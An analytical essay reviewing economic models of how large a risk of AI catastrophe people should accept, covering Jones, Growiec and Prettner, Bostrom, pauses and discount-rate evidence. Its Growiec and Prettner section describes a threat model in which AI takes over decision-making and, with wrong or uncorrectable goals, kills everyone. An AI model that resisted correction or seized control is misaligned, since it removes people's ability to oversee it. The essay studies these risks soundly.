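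The 91% therefore comes mostly from AI saving a shrinking population, and little from how much each person gains by living longer. Jones argues that the effect on population growth is not essential, and gives an example without it. If the same number of people are born every year and AI doubles how long they live, the population eventually doubles, and a planner who does not discount the future should accept a risk of up to 50%. An earlier draft of *The A.I. Dilemma* has a similar example, in which a world lasts 10,000 years and has a million births a year. Halving mortality raises the population from 100 million to 200 million, and the break-even risk again approaches 50%. Both examples support the direction of the original result, but the acceptable risk is much lower than 91%.

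Jones holds the birth rate fixed, but the planner would accept more risk if AI could also raise it. Suppose AI brings 10% growth, halves mortality and adds half a percentage point to the birth rate. With a gamma of 2 and the original 1% rate, the break-even risk rises from 29% to 53%. As population growth approaches the planner's rate of time preference, the break-even risk approaches 100%. The planner counts each extra person as much as the last, so a large enough population justifies almost any gamble. A planner who gave each extra person less weight than the last would be more cautious. A selfish citizen gains nothing from the extra births, so her break-even risk stays at 29%.

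Houlden summarises a later version of the model in which people discount their own lives at one rate and society discounts future generations at another. If people discount their own lives at 1% a year and a singularity doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the break-even risk is 25%. Jones uses the same figure in his later talks.

### Should poorer people accept more risk?

An extra thousand dollars is worth more to someone who is poor, so Jones suggests that people in poor countries, and poor people in rich countries, should be more willing to accept the risk. In his stopping model, an AI that brings 10% growth is worth switching on if the yearly risk is below 10% divided by v, the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. With a gamma of 2, the limit is 1.7% for an American with average consumption, 4% for someone with half as much (whose v is 2.5), and 0.8% for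 someone with twice as much. Jones told SIEPR that rich countries such as the United States may therefore not be the most willing to take the risk.

The direction of the effect is plausible, but the model cannot be used to estimate its size. With a gamma of 2, the utility function reaches zero at a seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year, implying that anyone poorer is no better off alive than dead. With a gamma of 3, the threshold is about $11,000. Much of the world's population lives on less than that and plainly values being alive.

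The evidence on the VSL also points to a smaller effect. If the VSL is proportional to income, as HHS assumes, v does not change with income. The poor should then accept more risk only if AI would raise their incomes or life expectancy by a larger proportion. AI could well do this, since poor countries have more room to catch up and more deaths that existing medicine could prevent.

### Ordinary growth and pauses

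Jones's stopping model assumes that the economy does not grow without AI. Houlden adds ordinary growth of 2% a year and spreads the risk over the years the AI runs. With 10% growth from AI, a yearly risk of 1% and a gamma close to 1, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15, so the total risk society should accept falls from about 31% to 14%. With a gamma of 2 or 3, society should no longer switch the AI on. Ordinary growth makes much less difference if AI brings 30% growth, because 2% is then a poor substitute for it.

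Houlden also considers a six-month pause before an AI that brings 30% growth. The pause lowers the yearly risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%, and the economy grows at 2% during the pause. In most cases, the pause does slightly more harm than good. It helps only if gamma is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger reduction. In the best case, the pause raises the value of the future by 3.3%, while typical losses are around 0.4%.

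A pause helps the people who are least averse to risk because they would run the AI for much longer. With 30% growth and a 1% yearly risk, Jones's original model implies 80 years of use for a gamma of 1 but five years for a gamma of 2. Cutting the yearly risk by a tenth removes much more danger over 80 years than over five. If people instead had to choose between permanent use and none, as in the one-time gamble, even the most cautious would benefit from a lower risk for as long as they used the AI.

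If society can choose how long to pause, and each year of waiting cuts the yearly risk by 10%, a long pause is best in some of Houlden's cases. A five-year pause would cut the yearly risk from 1% to 0.6%, and a 13-year pause would cut it to 0.27%. In August 2025 Houlden reported that the code behind these results had an error that made it miss some of the best choices, and that corrected code finds more cases in which a pause is worthwhile. Houlden assumes the rate at which waiting reduces the risk, and he stresses that a pause without safety research would probably achieve little.

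### Why Growiec and Prettner accept far less

In Jones's one-time gamble, the danger is over as soon as people survive the arrival of AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* considers what happens if it is not. The two economists assume that very fast growth requires an AI takeover, in which machines make society's most important decisions, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. After a takeover, people can die in two ways. The AI may have the wrong goals from the start and kill everyone immediately. Or its goals may be right at first but impossible to correct, so that it kills everyone later, when circumstances change or side effects build up. The probability of doom is

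p1 × p2 × (p3 + (1 − p3) × p4)

where p1 is the chance that transformative AI arrives, p2 the chance that it then takes over, p3 the chance that its goals are wrong from the start, and p4 the chance that people cannot correct goals that were right at first. If a takeover is certain and p3 and p4 are both 10%, the probability of doom is 19%.

A benevolent planner chooses between AI and growth of 1.75% a year with no risk from AI. In the baseline, where AI brings 30% growth, the discount rate is 3% and gamma is 1.5, the planner accepts at most a 0.28% risk of immediate extinction. If the immediate risk is only 0.003%, the planner also accepts up to a 1.2% chance of an uncorrectable AI that kills everyone after 50 years. The planner accepts certain extinction only if it comes at least 196 years after the takeover. If the yearly risk keeps rising as people grow richer, the planner practically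 always refuses AI. The acceptable risk of immediate extinction is about 1 in 87,000 with a gamma of 2 and 45% with a gamma of 1.

A threshold of 0.28% for 30% growth looks inconsistent with Jones, who accepts a higher risk for 10% growth even with a gamma of 3. The results differ mainly because the two papers assume different values for a year of life. Delayed extinction cannot explain the gap, since both the 0.28% and Jones's gamble refer to immediate extinction.

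Jones chooses his utility function so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption, in line with the VSL. *The Economics of p(doom)* instead sets utility to zero at the minimum consumption needed to survive. Its results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum, so someone who spends $47,000 a year could survive on $1 a year. Utility at today's consumption is then far above zero and so close to its ceiling that more consumption adds hardly anything. With a gamma of 1.5, a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, or $17 million at Jones's figure for American consumption. With a gamma of 2, it is worth 47,000 years of consumption. People who take dangerous jobs for an extra $1,000 a year do not value life this highly.

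Repeating the calculation with a year of life worth six years of consumption, and everything else in the baseline unchanged, gives very different thresholds:

| What the planner accepts, with a gamma of 1.5 | *The Economics of p(doom)* | If a year of life is worth six years of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| Highest risk of immediate extinction | 0.28% | 16% |
| Highest chance of an uncorrectable AI that kills everyone after 50 years | 1.2% | 68% |
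| Earliest date for certain extinction | 196 years | 63 years |

With a gamma of 2, the highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction rises from 1 in 87,000 to 8%. The planner readily tolerates delayed extinction because, at a discount rate of 3%, everything more than 50 years from now makes up only about a fifth of the value of the future. Someone who cares about her grandchildren may well reject that discount rate, but the low thresholds in the original paper do not come from concern for grandchildren.

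The correction has less effect on the paper's estimates of what safety is worth. Even with a gamma of 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, for ever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. With a year of life worth six years of consumption, the figure is still 80%. The sacrifice is smaller than it sounds, because consumption that grows at 30% a year makes up for the loss of 87.5% in about seven years. The result is therefore weak evidence of what people would give up before the growth arrives.

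Growiec and Prettner also leave longer lives out of their main results. They accept that medical progress would favour taking the risk, but they treat it as reducing the risk of extinction from other causes, such as asteroids and pandemics, and that risk is tiny compared with the risk from AI. This comparison is right for someone who cares only whether humanity survives, but for people who will die within decades anyway, the relevant risk is their own mortality, which is far larger. If 1 percentage point of the 3% discount rate stands for ordinary mortality, and AI halves that mortality, the corrected 16% rises to 30%.

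## Nick Bostrom's model of life extension and the timing of superintelligence

Bostrom's model is about the value of extra years of life and leaves out economic growth, whereas Jones's is mainly about the value of extra income. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper, considers only the interests of people alive today. It concludes that they should often accept a high risk of catastrophe, but also that a short pause just before launch is often worthwhile. In 2003, Bostrom argued that the interests of future generations can justify even very long delays.

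Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is more like heart surgery than Russian roulette, the comparison made by Roman Yampolskiy and others. A patient with advanced coronary disease may die on the operating table, but has only months to live without the operation. Similarly, 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes that superintelligence might prevent. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for a global ban in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" is equally true.

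The surgery comparison works well for someone who cares only about their own survival, because surgery may save the patient's life, while Russian roulette offers the player nothing. It works less well for humanity, which can continue without superintelligence even though everyone now alive will eventually die.

### Launching now or never

The world's life expectancy at birth is about 73 years and its median age is a little over 30, so Bostrom assumes the average person has 40 years left. He bases the 1,400 years after a successful launch on the yearly risk of death for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, which is about 0.07%. Together, these figures give the break-even risk of 97%.

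If ageing proved too hard to stop and medicine added only 20 years, life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 60 and the break-even risk would be 33%. If life also became twice as good, the break-even risk would be 67% in this case and 98.6% in the 1,400-year case.

Bostrom calls 1,400 years conservative because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. But even the 60-year case exceeds the ten extra years that the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected from rapid AI progress.

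### How long to wait for a safer launch

In the next version of the model, people can wait while researchers make the AI safer. Their annual mortality rate is 1/40 (2.5%) until the launch and 1/1,400 after a successful one. The risk of catastrophe falls by a fixed proportion each year. If that proportion is 10%, for example, a 20% risk falls to 18% after one year and 16.2% after two.

Let P be the current risk, m0 and m1 the mortality rates before and after a successful launch, and r the continuous rate at which the risk falls (0.105 for progress of 10% a year). Waiting removes risk at a rate of r × P. It costs m0 × (1 − P), which is the chance of dying during the wait and missing a launch that would have succeeded, minus a small credit of m1 for the ordinary life lived in the meantime. People should launch when the gain no longer exceeds the cost, which happens when the risk has fallen to

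P* = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

If the risk of catastrophe is 10%, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers that risk by about 2.2 percentage points. The table shows the risk at which people should launch superintelligence and how long they should wait for the risk to fall to that level.

| Yearly safety progress | Launch once the risk is | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
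|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | none | none | none |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In Bostrom's model, people should launch early if safety progress is either very fast or very slow. When progress is fast, they should wait until the risk is low, which does not take long. When it is slow, they would probably die before waiting reduced the risk much, so they should launch despite the high risk. For example, if the risk of catastrophe starts at 50% and falls by 90% a year, they should launch within two years, when the risk is 1%. If it falls by only 1% a year, they should launch immediately and accept the 50% risk.

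The best delay is longest when the risk starts very high and falls slowly. If it starts at 99% and falls by 0.1% a year, the best delay is 58 years. If it never falls from 99%, people should never launch.

### Discounting, quality of life and risk aversion

Bostrom then adds three features of people's preferences, one at a time. The table shows their effect when safety progress is 10% a year.

| Assumptions | Wait from a 20% risk | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% | Risk at launch, starting from 50% |
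|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| Adding a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years | 15% |
| Adding life twice as good after launch | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years | 25% |
| Adding a gamma of 0.26 | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years | 21% |

Discounting lengthens the wait because it reduces the value of the distant centuries that a success would bring much more than the value of the next few decades. A better life after launch shortens the wait because each year of delay is another year of the worse life before it, but this effect has a limit. With a 3% discount rate and safety progress of 10% a year, people facing an initial risk above 34% should wait even if life after launch would be infinitely good, because waiting improves their chance of reaching it.

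A higher discount rate can shorten the best delay before launch if life afterward is much better. Impatient people care less about the distant centuries they might gain, which favors waiting, but they also dislike waiting for the better life, and this can matter more. With a starting risk of 50%, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the best delay from 10.4 years to 12.5 if life gets longer but no better. If life also becomes twice as good, the same change shortens the delay from 7.7 years to 5.7.

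A gamma of 0.26 makes people somewhat more cautious, but the risk at launch is still around 20% if the starting risk is 50% or more.

The same assumptions can be applied to the choice between launching now and never. With each addition, the break-even risks become:

| Assumptions | Life expectancy of 1,400 years | Life expectancy of 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 97% | 33% |
| Adding a 3% discount rate | 44% | 15% |
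| Adding life twice as good after launch | 72% | 58% |
| Adding a gamma of 0.26 | 61% | 47% |

Once people discount the future, the quality of life matters more than its length. A 60-year life that is twice as good justifies a 58% risk, while a 1,400-year life of ordinary quality justifies only 44%. Bostrom assumes the doubling and offers no evidence for it. In Jones's model with a gamma of 2, even infinite wealth makes a year of life only a sixth better. If superintelligence improved life by only a sixth, the bottom row would be 42% and 21%. For life to become twice as good, superintelligence would have to improve things that money cannot buy today, such as health in old age.

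### Pausing once superintelligence exists

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers have the actual system, because they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. In the main scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months after the system exists, 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for five more years, and 2% a year after that.

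If the system already exists and progress slows to 5% a year after 1.3 years of fast progress, the best pause depends on the initial risk. With a 1% risk, it is best not to pause, and with a 5% risk the best pause is 3.6 months. With a 20% or 50% risk, the best pause lasts for the whole 1.3 years of fast progress, which cuts the 20% risk to about 10% and the 50% risk to about 26%. With a risk of 80% or more, the best pause is 6.3 years.

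If people can also choose how quickly to build the system, they should usually build it quickly. Bostrom sums up the strategy of building quickly and then pausing before launch as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose that superintelligence is five years away, the risk is 20%, and safety research removes 5% of it a year until then. If people keep to this schedule, they should pause for nine months at the end and launch after 5.8 years, at a risk of about 9.4%. If they could instead build the system immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, they would launch 4.5 years earlier, at a risk of 10.5%.

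This result depends on the burst of safety progress being just as large however quickly people build the system. If that progress requires methods, tools and trained researchers that take years to develop, hurrying would reduce it. The strategy also depends on someone being able to stop at the right moment. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, notes in his newsletter *Import AI 445* that critics might compare this to catching a falling knife.

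In the last version of the model, the system's initial risk is unknown and equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut the risk by a fifth, and it fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with a 90% risk therefore fails most of its tests, but a 10% risk is hard to distinguish from a 20% one after only a few tests. The best policy in the model is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. If the system exists today and later progress is 5% a year, the average delay is 1.4 years when the true initial risk is 1% and 8.9 years when it is 99%.

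Tests raise expected utility even though they do not always make the launch safer. In that scenario, they lengthen the average wait from 3.9 years to 5.1 and lower the average risk at launch from 23% to 21%. If later progress is 10% a year, they shorten the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raise the risk from 15% to 17%, because people no longer delay systems that look safe. The gain in expected utility is less than 4% in every scenario. Bostrom points out that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

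### The old, the sick and the poor

An average delay hides conflicts between people's interests. The old and the sick are the most likely to die during a pause, and people whose lives are hard have less to lose in a catastrophe, so they should all prefer an earlier launch. Bostrom notes that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries. Their populations are younger, which might make them more patient, but they also die younger.

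Many philosophers and economists accept prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. On this view, society should launch earlier than the average person would choose. The strength of the argument depends on who counts as worse off, because an 80-year-old has little time left but has already had a long life. Bostrom does not think that past years weaken a person's claim. Suppose that a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30, and there is only one dose of a treatment that would let either of them live to 50. The 10-year-old does not seem to have a stronger claim just for having lived less.

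Someone might instead believe that about 70 years make a full life and that further years add little. On that view, society should wait much longer to launch superintelligence, because the old would gain little and the young could lose the normal lifespan they expect. Bostrom replies that extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. Even now, many old people value extra time highly. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

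Concern for relatives may make little difference overall, because it may lead grandparents to want a later launch and their grandchildren to want an earlier one.

The argument about poverty relies on the model's assumption that a successful launch of superintelligence gives everyone the same long life. If the treatments reached poor countries decades late, many poor people would bear the full risk but die before receiving the benefit, so they would have less reason to hurry than the rich.

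### How a pause could go wrong

The model treats the launch date as something people can simply choose. In practice a pause needs laws, agreements or restraint by companies, and Bostrom lists many ways in which it could backfire:

- A pause might come too early to be useful and make people less willing to pause later. If governments ignore calls for a pause and no catastrophe follows, people may stop listening to warnings.
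- Badly designed rules might add paperwork without reducing the danger. Research might also move underground, to less cooperative countries, or into military programmes that the rules exempt.
- Debate about a pause might convince governments that AI is strategically vital and intensify the race between them. Countries might cheat on an agreement, or come into conflict over accusations of cheating.
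- Enforcement might require a powerful system of control, which could make the world more totalitarian.
- Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances explosively when it ends. In the extreme case, people could by then run superintelligence on consumer hardware.
- The world would remain exposed for longer to dangers that more advanced AI could reduce, including those from existing AI. A recession could also make people more pessimistic and more hostile to one another.
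- Campaigns for a pause might radicalise some supporters, and AI companies might respond by closing ranks and sidelining safety researchers.
- A temporary pause might become permanent.

Bostrom sees the fewest problems with a pause by the leading developer, which could use some of its lead for extra safety work. Such a pause needs no regulator and ends when a competitor catches up, but leads are now only a few months long. A government moratorium could last longer, but it carries more risk of bureaucracy, militarisation and delay beyond what safety requires. A worldwide ban with effective inspections could prevent research from moving elsewhere, but would be the most likely to become permanent. Bostrom also considers a limited agreement between the United States and China to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres are idle.

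The paper gives no probabilities for these failures, so the list cannot show that a pause would do more harm than good. Many of the problems depend on how a pause is designed. A time limit would make a pause less likely to become permanent, and limits on chips would reduce the sudden jump when it ends. Bostrom acknowledges that there could also be benefits outside the model, such as more money for safety research as an alternative to a pause.

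### Does the model exaggerate the cost of waiting?

The annual mortality rate of 2.5% is too high for estimating deaths during a short delay. It gives the right remaining life expectancy, 40 years, only if people are as likely to die next year as in any later year. Most people alive today are young or middle-aged, and their chance of dying will rise as they age. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the world's population.

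This difference greatly affects the best delay. With safety progress of 10% a year and a starting risk of 20%, a mortality rate of 0.8% lengthens the wait from eight months to 11 years if people care only about years of life, so they should launch at a risk of 6% instead of 19%. The wait should be slightly shorter than 11 years because the death rate of people now alive will rise during it. If people also discount at 3% and expect life to become twice as good, they should wait a little over two years instead of launching at once.

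The break-even risk also changes if people discount the future. At a 3% rate, 40 certain years are worth 23 present years, but only 18 if 40 years is the average under a constant mortality rate. The break-even risk for 1,400 years of ordinary quality would be 28% in the first case and 44% in the second. Real lifespans are neither certain nor as unpredictable as the model assumes, so the right figure lies between the two.

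A gamma of 0.26 may also be too low. It implies that people should accept a 40% risk of death to double their remaining life from 40 years to 80, which many would surely refuse. The studies that Bostrom relies on typically imply a gamma between 0.15 and 0.35. At the top of that range, the best wait when the starting risk is 20% is 1.9 years instead of 1.1. But these studies are about ordinary lifespans, and extending their results to 1,400 years takes a lot of guesswork.

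With a gamma of 0.8, someone would accept only a 13% risk to double the 40 years. In the full model, with discounting and a life twice as good, that value lowers the break-even risk from 61% to about 23% and lengthens the wait to about six years when the risk starts at 20%. Gamma cannot reach 1 in this model, because immediate death would then be infinitely bad and people would refuse even the smallest risk of it. Modeling a person's caution about very long lives might therefore require a different utility function.

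Bostrom accepts that medicine could also improve without superintelligence, which would make waiting safer. If people expected the rate of age-related decline to fall by 90% within five years, most could reasonably wait 50 years for a much safer launch. He also tests an extreme case in which mortality drops to 1 in 1,400 once the system exists but before it is launched. With a starting risk of 50% and later safety progress of 5% a year, the best pause then rises from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 if the discount rate is only 1.5%. If mortality instead doubles because AI makes the world more dangerous, the best pause for a starting risk of 20% falls from 1.3 years to 6.6 months.

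However, Bostrom never estimates how likely a medical breakthrough is, so his main results leave it out. He argues that new treatments need long trials and take years to reach most of the world. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts, who expect only modest gains in life expectancy if AI progress is slow, would probably agree. The chance of a breakthrough without superintelligence is therefore a reason to delay somewhat longer, especially for young people, but probably not for 50 years.

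Another objection is that people who follow the model would never launch, because the best delay might be three years now and still be three years when they check again next year. This doesn't happen in the basic model, because the risk falls while they wait. With a 3% discount rate, a 20% initial risk and safety progress of 10% a year, the best delay is 2.6 years. A year later, the risk is 18% and the remaining delay is 1.6 years.

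The objection has some merit when gamma is above zero. The utility function then makes the first moments of further life extremely valuable, so there is always some reason to wait a little longer, if only for seconds. Someone who recalculated continuously would therefore never launch, while someone who recalculated once a year would launch slightly later than planned. After waiting one of the original 1.1 years, they would find that they should wait about half a year more.

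Bostrom worries about endless delay for other reasons. People may keep putting off a frightening decision. At any given time, the people in charge may also be young and healthy enough to prefer waiting. Competition would probably prevent endless delay unless a single company or international body controlled the launch.

### What people want besides a longer life

Many readers took the 97% in the simplest model as a claim about what risk is acceptable. Bostrom replies that it is only the highest risk at which launching would raise life expectancy, and that he added the later models because so much else matters. The paper also says that its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. His reply is a fair answer about the 97%, but in the more realistic versions launching is still often the better choice at a risk of 10% to 25%, which is also very high.

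In a footnote, Bostrom allows the risk to mean the expected share of humanity that dies. In the simplest model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is therefore no worse than the certain death of 97% of people, if the survivors get 1,400 years each. Most people would find it appalling to accept those certain deaths in exchange for the survivors' long lives. Bostrom answers that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that the lottery would leave survivors and victims with very unequal lives. But anyone who cares about humanity's survival has a strong reason to think the 97% chance of extinction is even worse, since it would probably leave nobody to rebuild.

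Ordinary people also want their children to be happy, humanity to continue, and perhaps the world to be one they understand, and Bostrom agrees. He thinks concern for children favours a later launch and concern for parents an earlier one, and that AI could explain the world better than anyone does now. The wish for humanity to continue is the hardest to fit into his model, because the paper deliberately leaves it out. Bostrom defends studying one part of ethics at a time, but says he would not endorse the part he studies here as the whole truth.

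The paper leaves out future generations. An earlier generation that reasoned this way would have staked humanity's future on any project with more than a 3% chance of giving its members 1,400 years of life. Few people today would want their ancestors to have taken that bet. The paper's results are therefore best read as the risk people would accept if they cared only about the length and quality of existing people's lives. Concern for humanity's future would lower the risk they would accept.

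The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, fears that politicians and AI executives will use Bostrom's paper to justify rushing. He calls its restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions as mere calculations. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000.

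Launching at a 95% risk is best only under the extreme assumptions that people care equally about every future year and that safety research achieves almost nothing. With a 3% discount rate and no safety progress, someone should never launch at that risk. Häggström may well be right about what ordinary people would say, but the 1% figure is harder to reconcile with the risks they take for money. Evidence on the VSL suggests that people would accept a 1% risk of death for about $110,000. Someone who would do so should also accept that risk for centuries of healthy life, unless they greatly value humanity's survival or do not want to live that long.

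Häggström's strongest objection is that the paper never mentions consent. He thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. In reply to a similar complaint, Bostrom says a patient can benefit from an analysis of the risks and still make the final decision, and that an analysis of AI's risks is likewise useful whoever ought to decide. Both can be right. The model can help people work out what they would consent to, but a developer who launched because of its results would still be imposing the risk on billions of people without their consent.

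## How heavily people discount the future

Jones and Bostrom assume a discount rate instead of measuring one. In Bostrom's simplest model, a rate of 3% cuts the break-even risk by more than half. Estimates of how heavily people discount the future range from under 3% a year to over 30%. Many of these estimates also reflect other factors, such as a shortage of cash or doubt that a promised payment will arrive.

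### Choices about money

When the American armed forces shrank in the early 1990s, more than 65,000 people who left had to choose between a lump sum and an annuity, which pays a smaller amount every year. Pleeter and Warner (2001) calculated in *The Personal Discount Rate* that anyone with a discount rate below 17% would have done better with the annuity. Most people took the lump sum, which saved taxpayers $1.7 billion. The estimated rates ranged from 0% to over 30% and varied with factors including education, age and number of dependents.

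A later choice suggests that military personnel are much more patient. Between 2001 and 2007, service members in their fifteenth year could choose between a more generous pension and a less generous one plus $30,000 in cash. Horowitz, Tate and Warner (2017), in *Discount Rate Analysis for Blended Retirement System Lump Sum Payments*, report an average discount rate of 5.7% after inflation, compared with 12% to 13% for the earlier choice. They think the lower figure better predicts what people do at an ordinary retirement, which is voluntary and comes with years of warning. People who leave a career at short notice may choose cash because they need it.

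Croatian pensioners looked even less patient. In 2005 their government owed about 430,000 of them compensation, typically worth about a year's household income, for an unconstitutional pension cut. They could take half the money in four payments by the end of 2007, or all of it in six yearly payments from 2007 to 2012. Waiting offered a return of 26.6% a year when inflation was about 4%, yet 71% took the earlier payments.

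*Empirical Determinants of Intertemporal Choice* (Brown, Ivković and Weisbenner, 2013) surveyed the pensioners afterwards. People were more likely to take the early money if they were short of cash, in poor health or doubtful that the government would keep its promises. Some of those who waited were not especially patient but thought it important to get the full amount, however long it took. The survey also asked what return people would want for locking money away in a reputable bank for a year. Their answers predicted the real choice only among people who had enough cash and some experience of saving.

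Experiments produce the highest discount rates. *Individual Discount Rates* (Matousek, Havranek and Irsova, 2021) combined 927 estimates from 56 studies and found a mean of 80% a year and a median of 37%. Publication bias inflates these figures, as it does estimates of the VSL. Correcting for it lowers the mean to 33%, or to as little as 15% with some methods. People were less patient in laboratory experiments than in field experiments, and less patient about health than about money. Using real rather than hypothetical rewards made no systematic difference.

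People cannot be discounting their own lives at 33% a year. At that rate, a year of life two decades away would be worth a third of 1% of a year now, and even a very long life would be worth only about three and a half present years. If the value of a statistical life is $14 million, each of those present years would be worth $4 million, or about 70 times the average American's annual consumption.

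Present bias could explain part of the 33%. People with this bias mark down everything that is not immediate by a fixed fraction, then also discount it at an ordinary yearly rate. Cheung, Tymula and Wang, in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, find that people value later money at 94% of what it would be worth to them under yearly discounting alone, and other later rewards at 75%. Someone who marks later rewards down to 75% and also discounts them at 3% a year would seem to have a yearly rate of 37% over a one-year delay, but only 6% over ten years.

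Most of these studies cover rich countries. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) measured the patience of 80,000 people in 76 countries with about 90% of the world's population. Interviewers offered a payment today or a larger one in 12 months, and adjusted the larger payment after each answer to find the amount at which the person valued the two equally. They also asked how willing people were to give something up now for a later benefit.

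The patience score does not translate into a discount rate. People in the United States, Canada and Australia scored on average 0.73 standard deviations above the world mean, and those in Western Europe 0.49 above. South America averaged 0.21 below and sub-Saharan Africa 0.16 below. Discount rates estimated from American data therefore probably understate how impatient an ordinary person worldwide is, at least about money, though poverty may explain some of the gap. Differences between countries account for only 13.5% of the variation in patience between individuals.

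### Payments a century away

The benefits of a much longer life would arrive after most savings plans end. Property markets in Britain and Singapore give some evidence about such distant benefits. Buyers there can own a home permanently, as a freehold, or for a fixed term, as a leasehold. The price difference between a freehold and a 100-year lease on an identical home is what buyers pay today for the use of the home after year 100. If rents grow at a rate g and buyers discount them at r, this difference as a share of the freehold price is

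e^(−(r − g) × 100)

*Very Long-Run Discount Rates* (Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel, 2014) found that 100-year leases sold for 10% to 15% less than similar freeholds, which implies that buyers' discount rate is about 2 percentage points higher than the growth rate of rents. Rents grow by about 0.5% a year after inflation, so the paper concludes that buyers discount income more than a century away at less than 2.6% a year. If they discounted it at 6.5%, a cautious estimate of the return on housing, the price difference would be at most 1%.

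However, Silva and Szumilo (2026) repeated the British part of the study with public records in *Rates of discount past*. They found that shorter leases sell for less, but that the pattern disappears when they compare homes in the same building or allow for the original length of the lease. The lower prices may therefore partly reflect differences between buildings. *The Time Value of Housing* (2017), which uses older British sales, puts the discount rate at around 3% above rent growth for a 100-year horizon.

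Even an accurate figure would describe the market more than the individual buyers in it, because someone who expects to sell in ten years cares about year 100 only if the next buyer will care about it.

### Lives saved now or later

A break-even calculation is about years of life, so choices about lives are more relevant than choices about money. In *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994) put such choices to about 3,000 American households by telephone. In one version, the government can afford only one of two equally expensive pollution programmes, one that saves 100 lives now and one that saves 200 lives in 25 years. A follow-up question changed the number of lives saved in 25 years. The table shows the median answers.

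| Delay | Lives saved later that equal one life now | Yearly discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.3 | 16.8% |
| 10 years | 3 | 11.2% |
| 25 years | 6 | 7.4% |
| 50 years | 11 | 4.8% |
| 100 years | 45 | 3.8% |

Most of the discounting happens early. Lengthening the delay from 25 years to 50 raises the number of lives from 6 to 11, a discount rate of about 2% a year. From 50 years to 100, the rate is about 3%. These comparisons are rough because the answers come from three separate surveys.

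Respondents discounted lives almost as heavily as money, for which the median rate over five years was 20%. But many of their reasons had little to do with time preference. Among people in the Washington area who always chose to save lives now, 31% said technology would make it possible to save people in the future anyway, and 15% said the future was uncertain. Another 32% said one should live day by day, which is closer to pure time preference.

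Some people seem to have rejected the trade altogether, since 38% preferred saving 100 people now to saving 4,000 in 25 years. About 10% would rather save fewer people later than more people now, partly because they felt responsible to future generations.

Respondents also gave surprisingly little weight to years late in life. The median respondent judged saving one 20-year-old to be as good as saving seven 60-year-olds, although a 20-year-old has only about three times as many years left. About 40% would rather save 200 people aged 40 than 6,000 aged 60. Older respondents agreed with younger ones. But these are judgments about which strangers the government should save, and respondents may have thought it fair to favour people who had lived less. Someone who holds that view could still badly want to live past 80.

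There is less evidence on how people value their own later years. *How Much Will People Pay for Longevity* (2001) points out that the usual methods of estimating the VSL focus on adults in their prime and on immediate risks. Economic theory partly fills this gap. *Valuing Future Risks to Life* (Cropper and Sussman, 1990) shows that, in a standard model of saving, people discount future risks to their own lives at the interest rate they can earn. If her savings earn 3% a year, someone who would pay $10,000 at 70 to avoid a danger at that age would pay about $4,100 at 40, because that sum would grow to $10,000 by the time she is 70. The model shows how to discount the payment, but not how much she cares at 40 about being alive at 90.

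### What belongs in a break-even calculation

Most of what raises these measured rates belongs somewhere else in the calculation, or nowhere.

| What raises the measured rate | Where it belongs |
|---|---|
| Pure time preference | In the discount rate |
| The chance of dying first | In the mortality rate |
| Expected income growth | In the utility function, through gamma |
| Lack of cash | In the value of extra money now |
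| Doubt that the benefit will arrive | In the chance that AI delivers it |
| Present bias | Almost nowhere, because it cancels out |

People value future money less partly because they expect to be richer by then. If a person's income grows by 2% a year and her gamma is 1.5, an extra dollar next year is worth 3% less to her than one today, even if she is not impatient. Jones's utility function already accounts for this effect, so it has to be subtracted from measured discount rates to get pure time preference. Subtracting 3 points for growth and a few tenths of a point for mortality from the 5.7% in the military pension choice leaves about 2.5%. If long-run growth is 1%, the same correction to the 2.6% from property leases leaves about 1%. The rates for lives, which are 2% to 3% beyond the first 25 years, need no such correction.

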